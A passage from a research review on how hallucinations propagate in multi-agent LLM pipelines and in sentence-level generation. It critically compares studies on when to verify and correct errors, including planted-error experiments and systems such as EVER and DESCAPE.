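Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built such a pipeline from four copies of GPT-4o-mini. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst calculates changes and ratios, a Writer turns the results into a report of 300 to 500 words, and a Reviewer checks the report for internal consistency. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the Researcher's output for 140 financial questions, for example by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent. In their illustration, the Analyst calculates an 8.3 percent increase from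 a false cost of $71.2 billion. The Writer then attributes the increase to supply problems, and the Reviewer approves the paragraph.

Two detectors checked each agent's output. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without seeing any sources, and a simple program compared the numbers with reference values, including the Researcher's original figures. The table gives the percentage of the 346 errors that each detected.

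| Output checked | GPT-4o, no sources | Program with reference values | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Singh and Pawar conclude that errors become harder to detect as agents rework them. This is the most direct evidence for checking early because errors are easier to find then. The reasoning is plausible, since anyone with the filing can check a cost of $71.2 billion, but checking "an 8.3 percent increase" requires both years' figures, and a sentence about supply problems may contain no figure.

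Some of the decline may simply reflect errors that the Writer left out of the report, which would count as undetected because the percentages are shares of all 346 planted errors. In a second pipeline, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash without any checks, the false figure was still present in 96.8 percent of cases after the first agent, 92.2 percent after the second, 65.9 percent after the third and 60.7 percent in the final report. If the first pipeline behaved similarly, omission could account for the decline at the Writer's stage. It could not easily explain the decline at the Analyst's stage, where detection fell by 12 to 19 points but few false figures had disappeared. The evidence that reworked errors are harder to find is therefore strongest for the step from raw figures to calculations.

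A false figure can also disappear while a percentage based on it remains, so counting the figure alone understates how much of the error survives. The paper does not report how often GPT-4o flagged correct figures, and a detector that raised many false alarms could reach a 72 percent detection rate and still be of little use.

A stronger detector finds more errors but not all of them. Four other models detected between 51.4 percent (Llama-3-70B) and 87.0 percent (Qwen3.5-397B) of the errors in the Researcher's output. Percentages were easier to catch than dollar amounts, since a wrong profit margin often looks absurd while a wrong cost can look ordinary. The estimate that the best model would find only 60 to 65 percent of errors by the last stage is a projection from the decline in the table, not a measurement.

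### One check at the end or a check after every agent

In the second pipeline, Singh and Pawar compared three arrangements. One had no checks, and another used a program to compare the figures in the final report with reference values. The third ran the same program whenever one agent passed its text to the next, and attached a correction to any figure the program rejected.

| Result | No checks | One check at the end | Checks between agents |
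|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors surviving in the final report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Internal consistency, scored from 1 to 5 | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that "when you verify matters more than whether you verify". But the check at the end could only flag an error, because no agent remained to act on the result. The experiment therefore compared correcting errors with only detecting them, which gives little evidence about timing. A fair test would let the final check correct the report or send it back to the agents. Given the reference figures, a program could replace a false cost even at the end, but someone would then have to recalculate the growth rate and rewrite the explanation based on it. That extra work is a good reason to correct the figure sooner, but the experiment did not measure it.

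Because the final check changed nothing in the reports, the differences of 2.3 points in survival and 0.28 in the consistency score between it and the pipeline without checks reflect random variation. The checks between agents lowered the consistency score by 0.23, which is within that variation, but the drop in survival from about 60 to 16 percent is far larger than random variation.

The experiment also provides evidence about announced corrections. The program caught 266 of the 346 errors. In 87 of those cases (32.7 percent), the false value was suppressed but the next agent failed to pass on the correct one, which left a gap in the report. With checks between agents, 54.0 percent of errors were corrected, compared with 26.6 percent without checks, so about half of the corrections might have happened anyway. Singh and Pawar suggest putting the correct value directly into the next agent's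 input, which is closer to silent replacement.

They also use the results to argue that the last check is nearly useless. The check after the Researcher flagged 75.4 percent of the planted errors, the check after the Analyst 51.7 percent and the check after the Writer only 10.7 percent. They treat the remaining 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 percent as the probabilities that an error escapes at each handoff. But the earlier checks had already led to corrections, so the later ones had fewer errors to find. When the Writer finished, only 24.6 percent of cases still contained the false figure.

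| Check after | Errors flagged, share of all 346 | False figure still present | Flagged, as a share of those present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 75.4% | 96.8% | about 78% |
| Analyst | 51.7% | 70.2% | about 74% |
| Writer | 10.7% | 24.6% | about 43% |

The last column is a rough calculation from the published averages and assumes that each flagged figure was still in the text. It suggests that detection barely declined between the Researcher and the Analyst, then fell sharply once the figures had become prose. The errors that reached the last check were probably harder than average, because the earlier checks had missed or failed to correct them. A check before the figures become prose still looks more worthwhile, but the last one is not as weak as 10.7 percent implies.

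The planted errors were also large. Singh and Pawar did not test changes under 5 percent, which a program that tolerates differences of 2 percent would catch less reliably. A working pipeline would rarely have a list of correct figures, so it would need to look each one up in the filings.

### Later agents can remove errors too

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found that hallucination decreased from agent to agent. They ran 500 chains of two or three agents, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3-70B, on ten familiar topics such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. In the three-agent chains, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

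The design probably explains much of the difference from the financial pipeline. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, so it could return to the question and rewrite a false claim. All three models also know the topics well. In the financial pipeline, the later agents did not have the filings and could not know a company's exact costs, so they could only pass on a false figure or leave it out. The same contrast appeared between captions, where the model can still see the picture, and biographies of obscure people.

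The score may have fallen without the text becoming more truthful. It combines a language model's judgement with a measure of how closely each claim resembles a list of reference facts. It is not the share of claims that are false, which could not be 0.422 when accuracy is 0.789. A later agent could lower the score by dropping unusual details and keeping textbook statements, whether or not the details were true. The small loss of accuracy fits this explanation, though a change of 0.02 could have other causes.

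The results from Jamshidi and colleagues therefore support neither reason for acting early. They suggest that some errors disappear as work passes between agents, even without a monitor, just as some disappear when a single model tries again. In the unchecked financial pipeline, about 39 percent of the planted figures no longer appeared in the final report.

Delay can cause a different problem when agents repeatedly correct one another. *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* presents a mathematical model in which a correction that is too strong or too late makes a group of agents swing back and forth instead of agreeing. A version with one agent shows how this happens. Let x_t be the agent's error at step t, and suppose that a verifier reacts to the error it saw two steps earlier:

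x_{t+1} = x_t − d·x_{t−2},

where d is the strength of the correction. With d at 0.4, an error of 1 overshoots zero and then dies away. With d at 0.8, each swing is larger than the last, because the verifier keeps pushing against an error that has already changed sign. The boundary is at about 0.618, the inverse of the golden ratio, which is also the threshold that the paper gives for a delay of two steps.

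Experiments with five open models produced the predicted swings on tasks where agents hold a belief for or against something. The swings disappeared when the agents answered factual questions with grounding, because an agent that reached the true answer kept it. This result gives no reason to expect that a late correction would make agents less stable when the system can check the factual claim against a source.

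## Systems that check each sentence before writing the next

In 2023, within months of the first paper on hallucination snowballing, two groups built programs that check each sentence a model writes and repair it before the model writes the next. Both programs made the text much more accurate. But the groups scored the whole text, including the repaired sentences, so the scores do not measure how many later errors the repairs prevented.

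### Writing, checking, repairing, continuing

Varshney, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, had GPT-3.5 (the text-davinci-003 version) write articles on 150 topics, such as athletes, songs and elections. Their program goes through the same loop for every sentence:

1. The model lists the key concepts in its sentence, such as names, dates and places.
2. The program scores each concept by the lowest probability that the model gave any of its tokens. A model that doesn't know who the US president is might give "Joe" a low probability and then "Biden" a high one, so an average would hide the doubt.
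3. Starting with the least certain concept, the model writes a yes/no question about it and answers the question from web search results.
4. If a concept fails the check, the model rewrites the sentence using the search results.
5. The program adds the sentence to the text, and the model writes the next one.

In one example, the model wrote that the baseball pitcher Rick Mahler was born in Jupiter, Florida. The claim failed the check, and the model changed the birthplace to Austin, Texas, before continuing. This is silent replacement, with the right answer taken from a web search.

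The researchers based their case for early repair on articles the model wrote without repairs, labelling the first five sentences of each by hand. A sentence was more likely to be false than true if an earlier one contained a false claim, and more likely to be true if none did. They present these results in a bar chart without percentages, under the heading "Hallucination Causes Further Hallucination". But a mix of familiar and obscure topics can produce the same pattern even if no claim influences another, as in the earlier invented example. The researchers chose topics with long Wikipedia articles to avoid obscure subjects, which narrows the differences in difficulty but does not remove them.

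The full loop reduced the share of false sentences from 47.5 to 14.5 percent. Repairing false sentences after they were written can explain about two thirds of this drop. In separate tests, the web check caught 86 percent of false sentences, and the rewriting fixed 57.6 percent of those. Together, the two steps would fix about half of all false sentences and leave about 25 percent of sentences false, including a few that were true before the rewriting. Preventing later false sentences could account for at most the remaining 10 points, or about half a sentence in a five-sentence article.

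Even that much prevention would require each sentence to influence the next very strongly. If a sentence's error rate depends only on the sentence before it, the rate would have to be about 0.17 after a true sentence and 0.81 after a false one. That gap is about three times the one in Chakrabarti's mixed answers, though he measured single claims and these sentences contain about three concepts each. The required gap could be smaller if an error affects several later sentences.

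The search results may also have made the text more accurate in another way, because the program can add them to the model's input for the next sentence, which would help whether or not the previous sentence was false. Some repairs also changed the subject. In an article on Harry S. Kennedy, the model described him as the 35th US president, and the repair changed the name to John F. Kennedy. The researchers counted this as a failed repair because the sentence was now true but off topic. A model that continued from it could write an accurate article about John F. Kennedy instead of Harry S. Kennedy.

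Varshney and colleagues also tried the loop on 50 questions that take two steps to answer, where a wrong first step nearly always makes the second wrong. For example, a model must name the mortgage company Dan Gilbert founded before it can say where the company has its headquarters. The model answered 54 percent of the questions wrongly by itself, 38 percent with search results for the question, and 26 percent with the loop. The drop from 38 to 26 percent amounts to six questions, and may come from correcting the first step before the model writes the second, or from searching separately for each step.

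A false claim can also enter the prefix through the user's question, as in "Why are golf balls bigger than basketballs?" The researchers collected 50 such questions that GPT-3.5 had answered wrongly. It answered 24 percent correctly when given search results and 76 percent when the program first corrected the question. Correcting a false claim before the answer begins seems to help a great deal when the whole answer has to explain that claim.

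### EVER and its warning flag

*EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) uses a similar loop but distinguishes claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that it does not mention. After each sentence, the model extracts the factual concepts, writes a yes/no question about each, and answers "True", "False" or "Not Enough Information", either from its own knowledge or from retrieved evidence.

If the evidence contradicts a concept, the model revises that detail. If there is no evidence either way, it rewrites the whole sentence. The program then checks the new sentence. If part of it still has no support, the program marks the sentence "not sure" in a long text or can decline to answer when the answer is short. The model writes the next sentence only after these steps.

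The flag marks missing evidence, which does not always mean the claim is false. People examined 300 cases that the system labelled "Not Enough Information". In 65 percent the evidence did not mention the point, in 15 percent the reader had to infer it, and in 9 percent the claim was a matter of opinion. In the other 11 percent the label was wrong, because the evidence did support or contradict the claim.

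Kang and colleagues tested the system on biographies of 183 people, using FActScore, the percentage of individual facts in a text that a reference source supports. Two of the comparison methods revise a finished draft. In Chain-of-Verification, a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them separately and then writes a new version. RARR searches for evidence about the draft and edits the unsupported parts while trying to preserve the rest.

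| Model | Evidence for EVER's checks | Unchecked answer | Revised after drafting | EVER | Search results before writing, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Model's own knowledge | 71.8 | – | 75.2 | – |
| Llama 65B | Model's own knowledge | 55.9 | 71.4 (Chain-of-Verification) | 72.9 | – |
| Llama 2 7B | Web search | 36.8 | 37.8 (RARR) | 76.9 | 79.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Web search | 71.8 | 74.3 (RARR) | 94.5 | 92.7 |

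### Why these scores do not isolate timing

The 39-point gap between EVER and RARR on Llama 2 7B may not be due to early correction alone, because the methods differ in much more than timing. RARR is designed to keep the original text, while EVER can rewrite whole sentences. RARR improved this model's score by only one point, so it left most of the model's errors in place. A method that rewrote sentences as freely as EVER, but after the draft was complete, might have done far better than RARR.

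Access to evidence seems to matter more than checking each sentence. When Llama 2 7B received search results before it wrote, and nothing checked its text, it scored 79.4, compared with 76.9 for EVER. The best version of EVER combined search results with checking and scored 86.4.

The difference from Chain-of-Verification is only 1.5 points, and Kang and colleagues copied that method's score from its own paper instead of running it on their setup. Their own scores varied by about as much when they let GPT-3.5 Turbo repair each sentence up to four times, moving from 94.5 to 94.7, 95.2 and 93.8. Chain-of-Verification also writes its final version after the checks, so a corrected birthplace can influence later sentences there too.

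EVER gave the exact right answer to 42.3 percent of 500 two-step questions, compared with 40.3 percent for CRITIC, a method that uses tools to revise a finished answer. Kang and colleagues suggest that CRITIC did worse because it corrects the chain of reasoning as a whole. But the CRITIC score also comes from another paper, and a difference of two points on 500 questions could easily be due to chance.

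Deleting claims from a finished text can also raise its score without preventing the model from making errors as it writes. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports large gains in accuracy from such deletion. FActScore does not penalize a biography for leaving facts out, and Huang recommends measuring factual correctness, informativeness and coverage separately.

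### The missing comparison

Varshney and colleagues noted that their checks would also work on a finished article. They argued, but did not test, that checking during writing is better because the model sees the corrected sentences and can then write more accurate and coherent ones.

A test comparing correction during writing with correction afterwards would use the same detector, evidence and repairer on the same drafts. The model writes a complete answer, and the detector finds the first false sentence. In both versions, the repairer replaces that sentence and changes nothing else. In the "after" version, the rest of the draft stays as it was, while in the "during" version, the program deletes the rest and the model continues from the replacement. Only the sentences after the replacement count towards the score, because the repairer has not touched them in either version.

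The later sentences in the "after" version are those of the original draft, so they contain N₀ false claims. The later sentences in the "during" version contain N₁, and the difference is the downstream effect defined at the start. Sadi and colleagues came close to this test with their short answers, but they selected answers that already contained later errors. A full test would use all answers with a first false claim and add the two controls discussed with their experiment, which are a fresh continuation from the unrepaired text and a replacement with a wrong fact.

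A real system repairs more than one sentence, and what matters to the reader is the finished text. Suppose that a checker finds and fixes each false claim with probability r. Ilse Varga's biography has five false claims, and three of them disappear if the model continues from the right birthplace. Checking after writing leaves 5(1 − r) false claims on average. If the system checks during writing, it fixes the birthplace with probability r, and then only the false prize remains to be caught. Otherwise the birthplace stays wrong and four more false claims follow. The average number left is

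r(1 − r) + (1 − r)[1 + 4(1 − r)] = (1 − r)(5 − 3r),

so checking during writing leaves 3r(1 − r) fewer false claims in the finished text.

With r at 0.5, close to the rate implied by the tests of Varshney and colleagues, 1.75 false claims remain instead of 2.5. With r at 0.9 the advantage shrinks to 0.27 claims, and with a perfect checker it is zero, because both versions end up entirely true. Acting early still reduces the perfect checker's repairs from five to two. A whole-text score can therefore fail to show prevention when the checker is very good, and in other cases it can suggest prevention that did not occur.

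The calculation assumes that the checker works equally well during and after writing, which may not be true. The detector in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* checks names and other entities because they have clear boundaries in the text, whereas checking a full claim means waiting for the sentence to end. Contrary to Varshney and colleagues, *FactCorrector* (2026) argues for correcting finished answers, because a critic that sees the full text can give richer feedback, while correction during writing depends on good judgements about unfinished text. However, the financial pipeline of Singh and Pawar suggests that some errors are easier to find before later text has reworked them.

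Repairing a finished text can also fix the later errors if the repairer looks for them. *SERC* (2026) describes a method that corrects a fact and then updates the facts that depend on it. For Varga, it could change "a native of Styria" after correcting the birthplace. It then rewrites each sentence from the corrected facts without showing the model the original, so that the old wording cannot bring the error back. The researchers found that most such dependencies reach only one step, so a single pass was enough. The "after" version should include this kind of repair, because otherwise the comparison would favour acting early.

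Using the same drafts for corrected and uncorrected answers matters because a second run of the model would add random variation. *Cross-Lingual Legal QA for Vietnamese Labour Law* (2026) tested a corrector that works after writing and scored each answer before and after correction, so the retrieved documents and the draft were identical. Correction made the citations significantly more accurate in three of its systems, but the scores for whether the sources supported the answer fell slightly. A test of correction during writing could use the same drafts up to the first repair.

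### Newer systems that rewrite as the model writes

Systems from the past two years work on units smaller than a sentence, and several of them aim explicitly to stop snowballing. *Monitoring Decoding* (Chang, Cao and Lin, 2025) uses a larger model of the same family to check the text every few tokens. If the larger model gives the new tokens a much lower probability than the writing model did, the program rejects them, tries several alternatives and keeps the ones that the larger model rates most probable. The check gives earlier tokens more weight on the assumption that later text builds on them.

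With a 70-billion-parameter monitor, Llama-2-7B answered 72.1 percent of TriviaQA's general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 64.8 percent without one. Self-Refine, in which a model revises its own finished answer, scored 54.6 percent. The gap between the two methods may not be due only to correcting during writing rather than afterward, because only the first method had help from a model ten times larger. Having the larger model revise the finished answer would have separated the effect of timing from the effect of that help. TriviaQA answers are also short, so an early correction has little later text to improve.

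Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, argue that correcting text after it is written cannot effectively prevent snowballing. Their system, DESCAPE, estimates how much a candidate word's probability depends on a group of layers that matter for recalling facts. Unusually high dependence is more common at false words, so DESCAPE lowers the probability of candidates that show it. They compared DESCAPE with Self-Refine on biographies, using FActScore.

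| Model | Ordinary answer | Self-Refine (after writing) | DESCAPE (during writing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.1 | 50.7 | 67.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 47.0 | 47.8 | 47.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.7 | 44.0 | 40.8 |

DESCAPE was far better on Llama, no different on Mistral and worse on Qwen. If intervening while the model writes were the main advantage, it should have helped all three models. The scores cover whole biographies, so they don't show whether the gain on Llama came from fewer first errors or from fewer errors after them. DESCAPE tries to keep the false word out of the text, so even a clear success would not show what happens after a false claim is written and then corrected.

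Other systems go back and rewrite. *Token-Guard* (Zhu, Rong and Luo, 2026) checks fragments of text at each reasoning step, discards those that look false and generates new ones, to catch errors before they spread. *Latent Phase-Shift Rollback* (2026) describes a program that watches for a sudden shift in the model's internal state, deletes the last token and chooses it again after adjusting that state. For image descriptions, *Hallucinations Leave a Grounding Signature* (2026) describes a program that works without needing to know what the picture really shows. It returns to the point just before a doubtful object, bans the object's name and synonyms, and lets the model rewrite the rest of the description.

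Rewinding the text in this way would make the missing comparison fairly easy to run. The deleted continuation is what the model would have written without the repair, so researchers could save it and compare its later sentences with those in the new version.

Larger systems for long answers combine several of these ideas. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) describes a system that pauses while writing to check facts and search for more evidence, then updates a memory that the model uses as it continues. The system raised Llama-3.1-70B's VeriScore, another measure of factual accuracy, by 2 to 6 points. Because the memory supplies new facts as well as corrections, either could explain an improvement in later sentences.

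Two studies compare corrections made at different points, but neither compares correction during writing with correction afterward. In the reasoning experiment by Lu and colleagues, the model continued from every correction, so the experiment did not test corrections to a finished chain of reasoning. A system that halts instead of rewriting cannot provide the missing comparison, because it leaves no later text to score.

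*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a checker that reads finished solutions to math problems. One version stops at the first error and sends the solution for correction, and the other reads on past the error. Both started from the same draft solutions to 170 problems. The first reached the right answer on 77.1 percent and the second on 74.1 percent, a difference of five problems. Even if the second version solved no problem that the first missed, a difference of this size would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time. The first version also processed about a third less text, which is a practical reason to correct the first error before reading further.
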